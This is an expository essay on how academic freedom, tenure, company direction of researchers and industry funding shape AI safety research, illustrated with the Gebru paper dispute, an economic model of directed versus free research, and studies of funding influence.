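# Academic freedom and company control in AI safety research and the training of researchers

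## What academic freedom protects, and what a company controls

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them follow human intentions, and try to work out what goes on inside them. Developers of advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do much of this work on their own products. They employ many of the researchers and decide who outside the company may examine a model closely. University scholars work under an older arrangement, academic freedom, which protects their right to choose questions, publish findings and criticise others, including their own employer. The difference becomes clear when a result is unwelcome, as happened at Google in 2020.

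### One paper, two employers

In the autumn of that year Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, wrote a paper with five co-authors on the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Google's search engine already used one. They argued that such models were expensive and used a lot of energy, that their training data had grown too large for anyone to check for bias, that they drew research effort away from better ideas, and that their fluent output easily fools people. The paper surveyed other people's work and reported no new experiments. Its subject is closer to what the field calls AI ethics than to the catastrophic risks that occupy many safety researchers, but a safety researcher in a company depends on the same decisions about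 publication and employment.

Bender (2022) described what happened to the paper in a talk of the same title, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The paper cleared Google's internal approval process, and the authors submitted it to a conference in October and sent it to more than thirty people for comment. In late November Google asked Gebru either to retract it or to remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked what the company objected to. By 2 December she had lost her job. Bender says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google was unwilling to meet them.

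Dean also gave reasons for stopping the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports his saying that it "ignored too much relevant research" and that its authors had allowed only a day for internal review. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, found this odd, because reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's reasons may still have been sincere, but outsiders had no good way to find out, because Google both reviewed the paper and sold the technology it criticised.

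Nothing comparable happened to Bender at the University of Washington. She spoke to reporters under her own name, gave MIT Technology Review a copy of the draft, and said the episode was "underscoring the value of academic freedom". She asked the magazine to withhold the names of her Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions. The conference accepted the paper in December. Her co-authors still at Google could not put their names to it, while UW News, the university's news office, publicised it for the presentation in March 2021. Google's managers decided whether the paper could appear under their employees' names and whether Gebru kept her job. Bender decided for herself whether to put her name on the paper, and tenure largely kept the administration from dismissing her, though a doctoral student there would have had less protection.

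### Academic freedom and tenure

The usual American definition comes from the American Association of University Professors' *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*. The declaration divides academic freedom into freedom of research, freedom of teaching, and freedom to speak and act in public outside the university. It deals mainly with the last two, on the ground that almost every university already respected freedom of research, but that freedom is very much in dispute in AI research today.

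The committee argued that trustees hold an ordinary university in trust for the public, which supports it, so they may not run it as a private business. Professors are therefore "the appointees, but not in any proper sense the employees" of the trustees. The committee compared them to federal judges, whom a president appoints but may not instruct. Professors answer to the public and to their profession for their conclusions. The practical reason is that legislators and citizens can use an expert's advice only if they believe it is the expert's own, and even the appearance of another motive undermines that belief.

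The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which professors and an association of colleges agreed on, gives scholars "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", so long as they perform their other duties. Research for pay requires an understanding with the university, and this applies to academics funded by a company. Tenure protects these freedoms. After a probation of at most seven years, a scholar holds a permanent post, which the university may end only for adequate cause, at retirement, or in a genuine financial emergency. Other faculty should normally help judge a case for dismissal. Scholars still on probation formally have the same freedom, but much less job security to protect it.

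Academic freedom does not, however, provide the resources for research. A tenured professor may decide to study how a leading model behaves after retraining, but the work requires computing power and a copy of the model, and the developer can refuse to provide either. Funding also raises questions about independence. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Academic minds 'vital' as fears grow over 'out of control' AI* (2023), Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, valued the institute's freedom from financial ties to AI companies. A £150 million gift from a private-equity billionaire made that freedom possible, so the institute still depended on a rich backer, though presumably one with less at stake in the findings.

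The AAUP's principles don't bind companies either. The US Supreme Court has treated academic freedom as a special concern of the First Amendment, but that amendment restrains governments, not private employers. Company researchers can still have a good deal of freedom in practice. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They feared that the norms were now shifting. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right about the dismissals, the freedom the researchers described was a working norm, which an employer can change more easily than a university can change tenure.

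### Peer accountability

A scholar whom no employer can discipline might go on being wrong indefinitely. The AAUP's 1915 committee recognized this risk. It claimed freedom for conclusions produced by "competent and patient and sincere inquiry", and it wanted other scholars, not trustees, to judge who fell short. Academic freedom in this sense comes with peer accountability, which means having to answer to competent researchers whom one does not employ or pay.

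*The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton's classic account, describes four norms of science. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. "Communism", used here in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, makes findings common property, so scientists have a duty to publish them. Disinterestedness bars scientists from bending results for gain, and organised scepticism requires them to withhold belief until they have examined the evidence.

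Merton thought fraud was rare in science because fellow experts could check the results, which gave scientists a selfish reason to behave, and not because scientists were unusually honest. He concluded that the incentive to cut corners returns when a scientist's main audience is laypeople, who cannot check. A developer that announces how safe its new model is speaks largely to such an audience. Merton also saw that the duty to publish conflicts with private property, and quoted an American court's ruling that an inventor may keep a discovery from the public altogether.

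Merely having critics is not enough, though. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, an essay of 1996, set four conditions for criticism that turns individual opinion into shared knowledge:

- There are recognised public forums for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- The community takes criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
- There are public standards to which a critic can appeal.
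- Members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and from no one's political or economic power.

The last condition separates peer accountability from a company's internal review. Dean wanted Google's process to be as rigorous as that of peer-reviewed journals, and perhaps it was. But the reviewers worked for the same company as the authors, and when Gebru disputed the verdict, Google used its authority as her employer to settle the matter. A developer can hire many experts and still have no one outside its payroll who has the evidence and is able to say that it has made a mistake.

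Outside scrutiny also fails, sometimes badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) includes the case of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between a childhood vaccine and autism, which took twelve years to debunk. Fear of losing one's reputation deters misconduct only when detection is likely and reasonably quick.

### Who holds which decision

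Control over research differs between universities and companies, and the difference is easier to see when control is split into control rights, each being the authority to make one kind of decision. Four kinds of researcher hold different shares of these rights: the professor, the company employee, the academic whose project a company funds, and the fellow, a newcomer on a paid placement of some months under a mentor. Applications to the best-known fellowship programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The table shows who typically makes each decision, though individual contracts vary.

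| Decision | Tenured professor | Company-funded academic | Fellow | Company employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The professor | The professor, within what the company will fund | The mentor and the fellow | Managers, with some room for the researcher |
| Hiring | The university, on faculty advice | The university; the company picks whom to fund | The programme and its mentors | The company |
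| Training of newcomers | The professor | The professor, often on the funded project | The mentor | Senior staff |
| Publication | The professor | The professor, unless the contract gives the company a say | The mentor, and the company if it hosts the work | The company |
| Access to unreleased models | The developer | The developer, perhaps as part of the deal | The developer, through the programme or host | The company, unevenly across teams |
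| Dismissal | The university, for adequate cause | The same if tenured, but the company can stop the money | Rarely arises, since the placement soon ends | The company, within employment law |

The developer appears in every cell of the access row. Even the tenured professor, who is secure against dismissal and free to publish, has to ask a company for access to what they study. An employee may have excellent access but no final say over anything else. The threat of dismissal hardly matters to the fellow, who will be looking for a job in a few months anyway, but the developers are among the fellow's most likely employers.

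### How safety research moved into companies

AI safety research began outside companies. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder also supports many safety organisations, traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. A few academics took it up too, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote on the subject in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set up a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues regarded the topic as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered safety researchers money, prestige and time. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from its commercial side. From around 2022, as the companies turned to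 selling products, they tightened control over what staff could publish.

The need for computing power did the most to move the research into companies. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. By 2025, a leading model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. Pay also drew researchers to companies, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Developers keep their best models closed, and many researchers believe that serious work on them has to happen inside the companies, although some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do. Speed matters too, especially to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to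 publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, likened three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere.

In 2022 industry produced 32 significant AI models and universities produced three, according to Stanford AI Index figures in Times Higher Education, so industry's share was already about nine in ten before the boom that followed ChatGPT had properly begun. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) puts industry's share of notable models in 2024 at 90 per cent. These figures show where the models that safety researchers study are built, but they don't directly measure where the research is done. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research do some of this research outside the companies, and governments have begun to build public computing centres that academics can use,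 but neither can compel a developer to open a model.

### Protection or drift

Developers' stated safety values are what they have publicly promised to do, or refuse to do, for the sake of safety. Does control over research help a company keep to those values or abandon them?

The protection hypothesis is that a sincere developer can keep its promises only by choosing its people and projects. Researchers free to pursue anything might spend their time making models more powerful, or publish details that help an attacker. So the company hires people who share its aims, assigns them to the problems it promised to solve, and stops work that would break the promise. Organising an institution around a purpose has academic precedent. The AAUP's 1915 committee recognised "proprietary" institutions, such as a college founded by a church to spread its faith, whose trustees must carry out the founder's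 terms regardless of their own views. The committee took no position on whether such institutions should exist, and asked only that they not present themselves as places of free inquiry.

A church college's trustees work under a deed that somebody else wrote, whereas a developer mostly writes its own values, decides what they require in a given case, and can revise them. This leads to the drift hypothesis, which is that whoever controls the research also has the power to reinterpret the values. Drift is a gradual move of the company's conduct, or of its stated values, away from what it first promised. It can happen without dishonesty, because each small reinterpretation can look sensible to the people making it, particularly if they hired everyone who takes part in the discussion.

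Some insiders think the pressure runs in this direction. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that developers have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that company-designed governance would not change this (InformationWeek, *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*). OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Hilton, who had left the company by then, said more narrowly that the public has "no good way" to tell whether a developer is keeping its voluntary commitments (Futurism, *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*). If so, a clean public record is weak evidence against drift, because the record could look much the same either way.

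The two hypotheses predict different behavior when money is at stake. Protection gains support when a developer uses its control in a way that hurts its own interests, such as holding back a profitable model or publishing an embarrassing result, for the sake of a value it had already stated. It would gain more support if developers with tight control over research kept more of their promises than developers with loose control. Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice supports neither hypothesis. Drift gains support when a company rewords a commitment shortly before it would have become expensive, when the staff who defend the original interpretation lose influence or leave, and when restrictions fall mainly on unwelcome findings.

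A single blocked paper can be consistent with either quality control or suppression. Google's treatment of Gebru's paper looks like quality control if managers held flattering papers to the same standard, and like suppression if they did not. The useful evidence would therefore be the papers that Google let through. Both hypotheses could also be true of the same company at different times, if founders who meant their promises built the means of control and their successors inherited them.

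## When directing researchers pays and when leaving them free does

A company that directs its researchers usually has to pay them more, because many scientists prefer to choose their own problems. In return, they work only on what the company considers most valuable. The economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built a mathematical model of this trade-off in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*. They were thinking mainly of industries such as biotechnology, but their distinction between scientists who have the right to decide their own projects and methods and scientists whose managers decide for them also applies to AI.

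### A research line in stages

The model describes a single line of research, such as the development of a drug, that goes through several stages. Each stage builds on the one before, and the research yields a product, worth V, only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative approach, which does nothing to advance the line. Scientists discover which approach they would enjoy only after seeing the previous stage's result. With probability α, they would choose the practical one without being directed to.

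A free scientist works for a wage of R, what they could earn in another occupation. A scientist who has to take the less appealing approach wants an extra z. A directed scientist has to do this with probability 1 − α, so the company has to offer them R + (1 − α)z. Aghion and colleagues also assume that everyone at a given stage has the same preference, so hiring more free scientists doesn't guarantee that one of them will take the practical approach.

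If Π is the value of reaching the next stage, the expected payoffs from one scientist are:

- Directed: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z
- Free: αpΠ − R

The company's payoff from directing the scientist minus its payoff from leaving the scientist free is (1 − α)(pΠ − z), so direction is better exactly when pΠ is greater than z. The probability α drops out of the condition because direction only matters when the scientist would have chosen differently. In that case the company gains pΠ and pays z.

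Π grows as a line of research gets closer to a product, because fewer stages remain at which it can fail. It is therefore better to leave researchers free early on and direct them later. Aghion and colleagues prove that this order never reverses, even if some stages are much harder than others.

Suppose there are four stages, with V = 100, p = 0.5, α = 0.5, R = 0.2 and z = 8. A directed scientist then costs 4.2 and a free one 0.2. The calculation works backwards from the last stage, where success is worth 100. The higher payoff at each stage becomes the prize for the stage before.

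| Stage | Value of success | Payoff if directed | Payoff if free | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 100 | 45.8 | 24.8 | Direct |
| 3 | 45.8 | 18.7 | 11.25 | Direct |
| 2 | 18.7 | 5.15 | 4.48 | Direct |
| 1 (first) | 5.15 | −1.63 | 1.09 | Leave free |

Only the first of the four stages is better left free, but freedom in that stage determines whether the research happens at all. A company that directed all four stages would expect to lose 1.63, so it would never begin. Leaving researchers free in all four would be worth about 0.13, and leaving them free in the first stage and directing them afterward is worth 1.09.

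The result depends on the final value, V. If V doubles to 200, directing researchers is better at every stage, including the first. Freedom in this model mostly saves on wages, which matter less when the final value is higher. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model to defend free safety research, because someone who thinks a line of research might prevent a catastrophe should set V very high. They should also care about the chance of finishing, which in this example is 1 in 16 under direction throughout and 1 in 256 under freedom throughout.

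Freedom does better when an employer can choose how many scientists to hire. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues, the first three stages are best done in academia. If a company takes over after the first stage, its higher wages lead it to hire only about two scientists for the second, and their chance of success is 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in academia. The chance that the whole line of research succeeds falls from 7.8 to 4.4 per cent. However, the example favours academia by setting academic wages at zero.

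The alternative approach may also be valuable, because a scientist who pursues it might have an idea that starts several new lines of research. When Aghion and colleagues allow for this, directing scientists is better only if pΠ exceeds z plus the expected value of those new lines. In the four-stage example, pΠ at the second stage is 9.35, only 1.35 above z, so even a modest chance of such an idea would make it better to leave scientists free at that stage too. A company ignores this chance because early work on new lines loses money at company wages. AI safety research began as something of a detour from established lines of research, although one field's history is weak evidence for a general rule.

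Better evidence comes from genetics. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health made agreements that loosened intellectual property restrictions on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research using those mice with research using mice the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research increased, mainly because scientists explored more varied paths. The academics could already choose their topics, so this supports the idea about detours only indirectly. But it suggests that freedom to choose a topic is worth much less when somebody else controls the materials, as developers control access to their AI models.

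### Why a company can't simply promise freedom

Some companies try to combine direction with freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But managers keep the right to intervene and will use it when doing so is profitable. A university's promise of freedom is more believable because its administrators' pay doesn't depend on profits, so they gain little from telling scientists what to do. Tenure strengthens that promise.

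Later in the paper, Aghion and colleagues let managers choose how much effort to spend on learning which approach is practical. Managers who don't know have to leave the scientist alone. The effort is more worthwhile as the product gets closer. In the four-stage example, the knowledge is worth about 1.3 to the company at the first stage and 25 at the last. Companies therefore become more controlling as their research nears the market, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the value of freedom.

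This fits with OpenAI and DeepMind tightening control over publication once they began selling products, though competitors were also catching up and leaks had become more damaging, which may help explain the change. Control over publication can also become control over topics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because nobody wants to put months into work that may never be published.

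All this assumes that managers can find out which approach is practical. They can for some safety work, such as testing a finished AI model for known dangerous abilities before its release, where a manager can specify the tests and see whether the team has run them. It is much less clear that anyone knows the right approach to keeping a system honest when it is more capable than the people checking it, and a manager who directs everyone to the wrong approach gets the drawbacks of direction without the benefit. So the model's case for direction is strongest for late, well-defined work. But an unwelcome finding would also cost the company most at that stage, since it could delay a product that is ready to sell.

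### What scientists will pay for freedom

The argument depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Comparing salaries across jobs is a poor way to test this, because the best scientists may both earn more and insist on more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, using a sample of biologists with doctorates who were finishing their first research posts at leading universities and medical centres. Stern recorded each offer's salary and whether the employer let scientists publish, rewarded them for publishing, and let them continue their existing projects.

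Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for an MIT economics course, reports that Stern's main sample had 164 job offers to 66 people. Across different people, jobs that were more open to science seemed to pay slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Among offers to the same person, these jobs paid about 20 per cent less. The pattern remained when Stern left out academic jobs, which matters because universities differ from companies in many other ways.

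The design is clever, but the sample is small and covers one field at one point in a career. It assumes that employers who allow publication don't differ in some unmeasured way that affects pay. Stern's measure also combines publishing with choice of project, so it is only a rough guide to z, which concerns the approach a scientist takes. As Williams points out, scientists might accept less money now because publications will help them get a better job later. If so, the discount reflects career planning as much as love of independence, and it could disappear if future employers stopped caring about publications.

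Aghion and colleagues put Stern's estimates of the cost of direction at roughly 20 to 30 per cent of salary and argue that they are too low. The estimates cover scientists considering company offers, so they exclude those who would never work for a company and whom only a university can hire. Direction also requires supervisors, whose wages the basic model leaves out.

Later work suggests that the price is lower for many people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of pay, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates who thought they were especially able put a higher price on publishing, but they also expected higher pay,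 so letting them publish didn't make them cheap to hire. In an earlier survey of 1,400 life scientists, Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that one reason for publishing was the chance to move to a better-paid job.

If z is zero, direction is better at every stage, and the model offers no cost-saving argument for academic freedom. Because researchers choose which sector to work in, a company may end up employing mostly those who mind direction least. That makes its research cheaper to direct, and it may also leave fewer people inside who would object to a bad instruction.

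None of these surveys was about AI safety researchers. The gap between doctoral stipends and salaries at OpenAI is far larger than the one Stern found, but it is a gap between students and experienced staff with scarce skills. A developer can also offer computing power and unreleased models. Some safety researchers probably value those more than the right to choose a topic, particularly if they couldn't study their chosen topic anywhere else.

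### Two projects and a change of values

Aghion and colleagues assume that the company captures the full value of a successful line of research and that its owner cares only about money. This is a reasonable simplification for a drug, but for safety research it leaves out most of the benefit, which goes to people who never pay the company. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow argued around 1960 that companies invest too little in research whose benefits they can't capture. Aghion and colleagues set this argument aside on purpose, to show that academia would be useful even without it, but an analysis of safety research has to include it.

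This example is invented and is not part of their model. A developer has ten researchers and two possible projects, a product project worth 60 to the company and a safety project worth 100 to society. The company gives the benefit to society a weight w, where 1 means it cares about public safety as much as its own profit and 0 means it doesn't care at all.

At w = 0.7, the safety project counts for 70 and managers assign all ten researchers to it. If w falls to 0.5, the project counts for only 50, and they move all ten to the product. The switch comes at 0.6, so a drop from 0.61 to 0.59 is enough to move the whole team, even if everyone still believes in safety.

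Suppose instead that the ten choose for themselves. Three would work on safety whatever the company thought, five would work on the product, and two would follow the company's lead because they want bonuses or promotion. Five people therefore work on safety while w is 0.7, and three after it falls to 0.5. If each researcher contributes a tenth of a project's value, the safety benefit drops from 50 to 30 with the free team and from 100 to zero with the directed team.

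Control thus makes research follow the values of whoever holds it, whether or not those values slip, and freedom weakens this effect in both cases. A directed team produces twice as much safety benefit as a free one if the protection hypothesis is right and w stays at 0.7, but none if the drift hypothesis is right. With these numbers, the free team does better on average only if the company has less than a 37.5 per cent chance of keeping w at 0.7. If seven of the ten researchers would always choose safety and only one would always choose the product, the free team does better whenever that chance is below 87.5 per cent.

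In these averages, the tenth safety researcher counts as much as the first, which probably favours directing researchers. If a few people can catch most of the serious problems, the three who stay on safety are worth more than 30, and a company that moves everyone loses the most valuable part of the work.

A company can also change course even if w stays the same. If the product becomes worth 75 to it, managers who still weight safety at 0.7 will move the team. Real products have become more valuable very quickly. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), revenues from the most advanced AI models have grown by more than 400 per cent in a year. A company's leaders may therefore truthfully say that they care about safety as much as ever while doing less about it. This example is invented, so only developers'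 actual records can show whether they have behaved like this.

If a developer hires researchers who share its mission, they will mostly want to do the work managers would have assigned, so direction has few drawbacks and rarely causes friction. Directed and free teams then look alike until the company's priorities change, when free researchers can continue their work but directed ones have to switch projects or leave.

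### Would free researchers choose safety?

Academic freedom works as a safeguard only if some researchers would choose safety work without being told to. For a long time there were very few. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, puts safety's share of accepted papers at 0.3 per cent in 2019. Most professors were free to work on safety and chose something else. A company that cared about safety and could assign people to it would have added more to the field in those years than another hundred tenured professors following their interests.

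By 2026 the share had reached 8.3 per cent, although that figure covers only two of the three conferences. Other counts vary with the definition and the sample. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, found that safety research grew quickly up to the end of 2023 but was still a tiny part of AI research. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, or about one in eight. The higher share isn't surprising, because the sample covers a narrower subject at institutions with unusually large AI programmes.

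The growth shows that researchers move towards safety once enough of them take it seriously, but not how many chose to do so freely. Company employees publish at the same conferences, and academics need grants, so funders also influence what they work on.

Free researchers can also all move in the same direction. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has become very popular with newcomers to safety. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, calls the surge "misguided" and attributes it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, listed more mundane reasons, including students' need for advisers and free pizza. If Hendrycks is right, a company can influence researchers it doesn't employ, and more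 than two of the ten researchers in the example would follow its lead. Freedom would then dampen the effect of a change in the company's values less than the example suggests.

Urgency is a more serious difficulty. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that free scientists coordinate without a planner because each adjusts to what the others have found. This process takes time and needs findings to be public, so it works badly if a developer intends to release a system in two months and the relevant results are confidential. *Why Academic Freedom?* (2010), a post on an academic blog about organisations, raises a separate objection, that Polanyi's argument has little force against an administrator who wants to intervene only slightly. It recommends the model of Aghion and colleagues as a more concrete defence.

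Some safety work needs people to do particular jobs by a particular date. If a developer finds that its model helps users make a dangerous pathogen, it has to assign someone to fix that before release, because waiting for a researcher to take an interest would be reckless. Researchers who choose their own topics might also all study the same fashionable question and leave dull but necessary testing undone.

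Research can also be coordinated without an employer's direction. Aghion and colleagues find that modest rewards, such as prizes or citations, can steer academics who only mildly dislike the practical approach, while those who care most about independence remain free. Steering everyone this way costs more than employing them and giving orders. Shared research priorities are a gentler method still. Singapore organised a scientific exchange in May 2026 to agree on some, partly to encourage public and private investment in safety research, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute published the result. Researchers can learn from such a document which problems their colleagues think are neglected, but nobody is obliged to work on them. That may be enough for questions that will take years. When a model about to be released has a fault, the developer's managers are the ones who can assign a team to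 it immediately if they want to.

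## How research funding shapes which questions get asked

A developer can move its own employees from one project to another. It can't reassign professors, but it can choose which ones to fund, and over time those choices may change what a whole field believes. This could happen even if the company never asks for a particular result and the researchers ignore where their money comes from.

### Choosing researchers for their methods

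*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can influence research by choosing whom to fund. Honest researchers in the same field often use different methods, and some of those methods happen to produce results that suit a company. In industrial selection, the company funds the researchers who already use those methods.

Their main example comes from heart medicine. An irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists around 1980 believed that drugs to suppress it would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse. His team tested them by counting deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and another researcher, named Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which takes days or weeks.

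Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called counting deaths "unreasonably expensive". The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels. Their measure became the usual one, even among people without company funding. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

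Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after taking company money, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. But when Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Holman and Bruner count this as selection, since the companies stopped paying for work they didn't like. Other researchers could see what had happened to him, though, and some may have become more careful, so selection and pressure are hard to separate in practice.

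Suppose 100 research groups study a product's safety, and 20 of them use a method that tends to make it look safe. A company funds those 20, which doubles their output. After each round, new groups replace all the old ones and copy their methods in proportion to how much each old group published.

| Round | Groups using the favoured method | Their output | Output of the rest | Newcomers who copy the favoured method |
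|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 50% |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 4 | 67 | 133 | 33 | 80% |

The method grows from 20 to 80 per cent of the field in four rounds, even though every researcher has reported exactly what they found. Replacing every group in each round is unrealistically fast. If newcomers replaced only a tenth of the groups each time, the method would take 19 rounds to pass 50 per cent. A company would have to wait a long time for this shift in an established field, but less time in one like AI safety, where newcomers arrive quickly and make up much of the workforce.

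Holman and Bruner tested the idea with a computer simulation of 20 scientists who compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding it is slightly better, succeeding 50 per cent of the time against 45 per cent for the drug. Each scientist's method distorts these rates a little, in one direction or the other. The scientists share their results and revise their beliefs rationally. A company pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods overrate the drug by more than a set amount, and newcomers copy productive scientists, though much more slowly than in the example above. Even modest funding made the scientists less likely to settle on the right answer. When they all used the same method, the company could not favour some over others, and its money made no difference.

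The simulation gives the company an advantage by assuming it knows exactly how much each method biases results in the drug's favor. In later simulations, the company had to learn this by trial and error and could still mislead the field. A more serious limitation is that the simulated scientists never question one another's methods, whereas real cardiologists eventually did, after about a decade and a great many deaths.

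Selecting which scientists to fund is also cheap for a company. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) argue in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that a company that wants to influence policy would do better to fund suitable scientists than to produce its own studies and publish only the favourable ones. It can then strengthen the effect by publicising the favourable results those scientists publish.

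This can happen even if the favoured method is no worse than the others. A developer that sincerely cares about safety could find 20 groups doing valuable but neglected work and make their approach standard in the same way. Company money can also widen a researcher's choices. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a finding from 2005 that industry-funded academics published more and were able to study more novel topics. Industrial selection therefore fits both the protection hypothesis and the drift hypothesis. The danger is that a company's funding may leave few people outside it who work differently and could notice if the company is wrong or changes its mind about what matters.

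### Sound research on something else

A funder can also pay for correct, useful research about something other than its own product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial distraction. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, and Coca-Cola funds research on inactivity as a cause of obesity. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but the research also helped tobacco companies by giving the public and regulators another cause to think about.

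In this account, technology companies have drawn attention to their users. Facebook argued in a study that users were more responsible for political polarisation than its algorithm was. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" to discourage people from sharing false stories. Such labels may well help, but researchers who mostly study how to improve users' behaviour will learn less about how platforms choose what to show users.

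Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this pattern in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and looked for authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or joint work with company employees. They found that 49 per cent of the papers had at least one such author. They also sorted the papers into five topics by the sources each cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. In the other three topics, including mental health, ties were about as common as in the whole collection.

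The most heavily supported tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies simply wanting to work with the most accomplished researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose people who already had suitable ones. Their definition of a tie is also broad, covering both writing one paper with a Microsoft employee and depending on Microsoft's grants, which are very different relationships.

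It's not obvious that AI safety research distracts from developers' products. A study of whether a developer's own model might deceive the people running it draws unflattering attention to the product. Research on malicious users is more likely to be a distraction. Strauss and colleagues complain that developers' reports on risk deal almost entirely with deliberate misuse and leave out harm from ordinary commercial use, such as addiction to chatbots. A developer's report on criminals using its model is useful, but it puts most of the blame on the criminals.

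### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues counted AI safety papers that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025, and found 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit only for its share of the authors.

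On this measure, safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' research on generative AI and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and on testing, mostly before release. University researchers produced most of the influential work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the papers for words connected with risks that arise once a product is in use. These words appeared in 6 per cent of the universities' papers on generative AI and 4 per cent of the companies'. That difference is small, but the differences on particular topics were larger. The table converts the researchers' counts into papers per 1,000 on generative AI.

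| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
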